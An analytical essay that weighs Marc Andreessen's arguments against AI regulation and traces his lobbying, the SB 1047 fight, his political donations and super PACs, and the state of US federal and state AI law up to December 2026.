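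Misuse is the only danger from AI itself that he accepts as real. He points out that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he says he doesn't know of any proposed misuse that is legal. If someone finds one, he argues, lawmakers can ban it. He also wants defences against misuse. For example, people could counter faked videos by using cryptographic signatures to prove that a recording is real. The episode summary also mentions vaccines that work against a broad range of diseases.

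Criminal law is a poor deterrent to someone who expects to die in the attack, and it mostly punishes the attacker rather than the company whose model helped. Andreessen accepts that prevention has to come first, so his argument depends heavily on how well defensive AI works. It probably works better against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, although many owners install it late. A new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and an attacker doesn't have to wait. Checking before release whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons would give defenders some of that time, and it is compatible with everything Andreessen proposes about defence.

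He says banning AI would be hopeless in any case. Plutonium is hard to get, but AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses and copy from open projects. Stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer and sent "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize chips. He is right about models that are already public, because once thousands of people have downloaded one, no government can recall it without searching many private machines.

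That is also a reason to be careful before publishing a very capable model, which takes much less surveillance. Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and only a few firms make those chips. The pause letter had asked governments to track large pools of computing power, not every laptop. Andreessen himself argued that an evil AGI couldn't get enough chips because they were scarce, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is "like air". His objection gets stronger over time, though, because as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, governments would have to watch smaller and smaller computers to control them.

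### The lesson of the bomb

Andreessen's favourite example of scientists' bad judgement comes from nuclear weapons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, later spoke of his guilt. In the essay, Andreessen quotes von Neumann's comment that "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", and he thinks the same vanity explains why people who build AI warn against it. He advises readers to watch what these people do and ignore what they say. This argument has some force against executives who sign warnings and keep building AI, but it is weak against Hinton, who gave up his job at Google.

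The rest of his case is the story of von Neumann and the atomic spies. In the clip from Fridman's show, Andreessen says military planners expected 100 million deaths in Europe from the world war that he thinks the bomb prevented. He also suggests that the spies made a "horrific mistake", because the Americans might have rolled back the Iron Curtain if they alone had had the bomb.

The Iron Curtain lasted only about 45 years, so the spies can't have added the 50 years he claims. They probably mattered less than he thinks. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so without the spies the American monopoly might have lasted until about 1951. Two more years would probably not have freed Eastern Europe without the kind of war that von Neumann wanted.

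If Andreessen is right that inventors judge the use of their inventions badly, then nobody should rely on AI engineers who say that AI is safe, or on Andreessen himself, who co-created the Mosaic browser. Somebody else also has to make the decisions. When Fridman asked who, Andreessen sensibly ruled out scientists and the ethics departments of technology companies, and looked to elected leaders, the public and a few intellectuals with judgement and humility. But the elected leaders of 2023 were considering whether to regulate AI, and he wanted them to leave developers alone. Under his plan, the people who build AI would go on deciding what to build and when to release it.

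He might reply that customers decide how to use a technology once it is on sale. That is true of a chatbot, but they have no say in whether a company trains a dangerous model. He also complained that scientists' moral arguments are much less developed than those of trained theologians or philosophers, but Bostrom, one of the people who did most to spread the fear of AI, is a philosopher.

### China

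Chinese dominance is Andreessen's greatest fear about AI because, he writes, the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to spread that model through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. According to the summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he estimated in 2023 that China was about a year behind, noted that it could download American research, and feared that American regulation would give it the advantage. The argument was useful to him in Washington, where his conversations about AI policy changed once he brought up China, as Mollman (2023) reported a month after the interview in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*.

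Since then the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. The a16z Show's introduction to his conversation with Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put Chinese open models only months behind the American leaders in early 2026, at a fraction of the cost. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a page for a talk by the firm's other founder, blames the Biden administration. It claims that Chinese developers took over open-source AI while officials "played Manhattan Project with closed models". It also claims that DeepSeek's models now run inside every major American company. That is surely an exaggeration, but Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

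The explanation is less convincing. OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, and in July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights. Congress has passed no law to license frontier models. So China caught up without the American regulation that Andreessen feared, which suggests that other factors matter more. He named one in a January 2026 episode of The a16z Show, saying that others seem to catch up fairly easily once one company proves that something is possible.

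Chips are probably China's main weakness. American export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, although they also give those companies a strong reason to develop their own. The controls are a government restriction on AI, and they may have done more to keep China behind than American developers' freedom has.

Wanting to beat China is also in some tension with wanting no limits on open-weight models, since Chinese companies can download those too. Andreessen answers that they can get American secrets anyway. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, he called the security of American AI labs "Swiss cheese" and compared the danger to the spies at Los Alamos. He added that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized". This is best read as a joke at the expense of people who compare AI to the bomb, since he did not want nationalization. If he is right about the leaks, keeping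 models closed protects less than its supporters think. But a government that feared China as much as he does could also regulate the labs by requiring them to improve their security.

If Chinese labs advance partly by copying American ones, slower American progress would slow them too, though probably by less. A six-month pause in 2023 would have cut the American lead Andreessen estimated by at most half. By 2026 the same pause could have erased the lead, unless China agreed to pause as well.

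## What did Andreessen do about AI regulation after the interview?

Andreessen fought AI regulation with another essay, lobbying, campaign money and access to Donald Trump. In 2024 he got the results he wanted in California and in the presidential election. But by December 2026 Congress had not overridden the states' AI laws, and Trump's White House had given AI companies a deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. His prediction that the biggest AI companies would seek regulation to shut out rivals has mostly been wrong, because most of them ended up on his side.

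### The manifesto

In October 2023, four months after the interview, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a defence of technology, markets and growth that runs to more than 5,000 words. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so holding it back was "a form of murder", as quoted by 404 Media. He also listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas rather than bad people. "Existential risk" came first, ahead of sustainability, tech ethics and risk management.

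If AI brings cures, more people will die if it is delayed, and those who want a pause should count those deaths. But someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can use the same reasoning to call haste a form of murder. Which argument is stronger depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Andreessen gave no estimate.

According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, his argument would have been powerful if he had stopped before the list of enemies. The list included ethics, though his own firm had a written code of ethics, and "trust and safety", though Meta, where he was a director, employed many people in that field. The criticism is fair, though Axios allowed that he may only have meant that people had taken these ideas too far. Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a sequel to the June essay and said that both were largely attacks on his opponents.

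In December 2023, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm, a16z, would start backing candidates who supported technology and opposing those who wanted to stifle it, regardless of party.

### California's SB 1047

The firm's first big fight over AI was in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they would not have needed a licence. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, the state could have sued.

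a16z argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the models alone. It also said that the bill would scare developers away from publishing open-weight models, because they could be liable for what strangers did with them. This was its best objection, and Wiener partly met it with amendments that limited developers' responsibility for copies outside their control and for models that others had heavily retrained. The firm's claim to be defending startups was weaker, given the $100 million threshold. Wiener also accused a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator of spreading false claims, such as that developers could go to prison if they failed to foresee a harm. The draft had threatened prosecution only for lying to the state, and he removed that too.

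The leading AI companies took these positions:

| Company | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and said that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government |
| Google | Opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of open-weight models |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, got several, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it |

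If Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture was right, the big companies should have welcomed this bill. It had sincere supporters as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, and its fixed costs favoured rich companies. OpenAI is the most telling case, because it opposed the bill only 15 months after Altman had asked Congress to require licences, a stricter measure. OpenAI may have been waiting for federal rules that it expected to shape, but a company that wants a barrier against competitors doesn't usually lobby against the only one available.

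Among the bill's supporters, Dan Hendrycks had the clearest conflict of interest. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that could have gained from a law requiring safety audits. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out the conflict.

Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could miss dangerous smaller ones, which is nearly the opposite of what a16z wanted. But he also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and earlier that month he had said he worried about a chilling effect on open source. Both were a16z's arguments, and the firm had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. a16z probably helped to defeat the bill, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi also opposed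 it, so Newsom may well have vetoed it anyway.

### Trump and the return to Fridman's show

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. Each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. AI was one of their reasons. They also objected to President Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency and his proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would have hit startup founders and investors.

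Andreessen later said that Biden's officials had told him that spring to stop funding AI startups, because the government meant to let a few large companies run AI under its control. If so, officials had described to him the cartel he warned about in 2023. But the only public evidence is his and Horowitz's word, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 was far milder. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

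Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. He would almost certainly have done so without a16z, since the Republican platform had promised it and he revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day. The firm's influence is clearer in his appointments. Sriram Krishnan, who had just left a16z, became a senior White House adviser on AI.

Andreessen returned to Fridman's podcast that January, for episode 458. By then he was helping the incoming administration as what he jokingly called an unpaid intern. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he had interviewed candidates for health posts but made no decisions. He said the United States and the European Union had both been "flunking" AI policy, and that Biden's government had intended to control AI as it had controlled social media and the banks. He thought the election had saved America from this. He also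 said Europe's rules were so harsh that American companies were holding back products there.

He had also become more hostile to people who disagreed with him. He called Hinton and Bengio Marxists or borderline Marxists and thought their politics contributed to their "doomerism". He accused them of lobbying for "ruinously destructive" laws. These attacks have the same fault as his talk of cults in 2023.

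Andreessen said that governments get companies to do what they want least through legislation, more through regulation, and most through officials directly giving companies orders or threatening them. He said that presidents, unlike kings, are not allowed to do this.

### Overriding the states

With Biden's order gone, the states were the main source of new AI rules, and a16z wanted preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state rules. Its best argument was that a startup can't keep up with fifty sets of rules. Critics usually replied that Congress had no rules of its own to replace them, so preemption would leave developers with almost none.

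In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order also called for a bill to override them. a16z had campaigned for all this, but the order would probably have happened without Andreessen. Larger companies had campaigned for the same measures, including OpenAI, which asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025. Trump's AI adviser,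 the investor David Sacks, also strongly supported the order.

In March 2026 Trump appointed Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, along with Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The council can only advise, so the seat is stronger evidence that he has access to the administration than that he influences its policy.

### Leading the Future

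Andreessen's largest known contribution to the fight over AI regulation was money. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported the launch in August 2025 of Leading the Future, a super PAC network with $100 million from a16z, people at OpenAI and other investors. It aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation and to secure light national rules that would override state ones. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In 2023 Andreessen had cast the heads of large AI companies as bootleggers, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors to this campaign against regulation.

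People who wanted stronger safeguards built a rival network, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections. This condition limits political spending less than it seems to, because a group that gets money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on politics.

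The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, and was running for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Andreessen's side had succeeded despite being outspent by nearly two to one, but the success was limited. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and he had the retiring congressman's support, so he might have won without the AI industry's help.

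The general election went badly for the network. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Nearly half went to Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called where they had spent money. Most of that money came from crypto, however, so we can learn little about AI from her count. Voters also did not necessarily endorse the safety movement. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, but Democrats won Congress that year, and much of the public anger was about data centres, which voters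 can oppose without fearing extinction. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly attributes the Democratic victories to that anger.

Anthropic comes closest to the large company Andreessen described in 2023, because it asks for regulation and could profit from it. But when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that the company had put its business first. If he is right, that is a form of regulatory capture. But the weak bill would protect large companies from stricter rules, whereas Andreessen had warned of strict rules that only they could meet.

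### The law in December 2026

By autumn 2026 the Trump administration was moving away from the policy Andreessen had hoped for. In September the president and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The White House also asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), which raised doubts about the centre's independence. All of this rests on the president's influence over the companies, not on any act of Congress,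 and it looks a lot like the kind of power that Andreessen told Fridman belonged to kings.

Support for preemption has weakened in Congress. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

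*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check the models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
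- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent checkers but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to the licensing that Andreessen opposed in 2023, though Hashim and colleagues think it would largely put the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

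Congress has passed none of them, so most of the binding rules still come from the states. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, and it has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely answers the objection about startups. New York's governor signed a version of Bores's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
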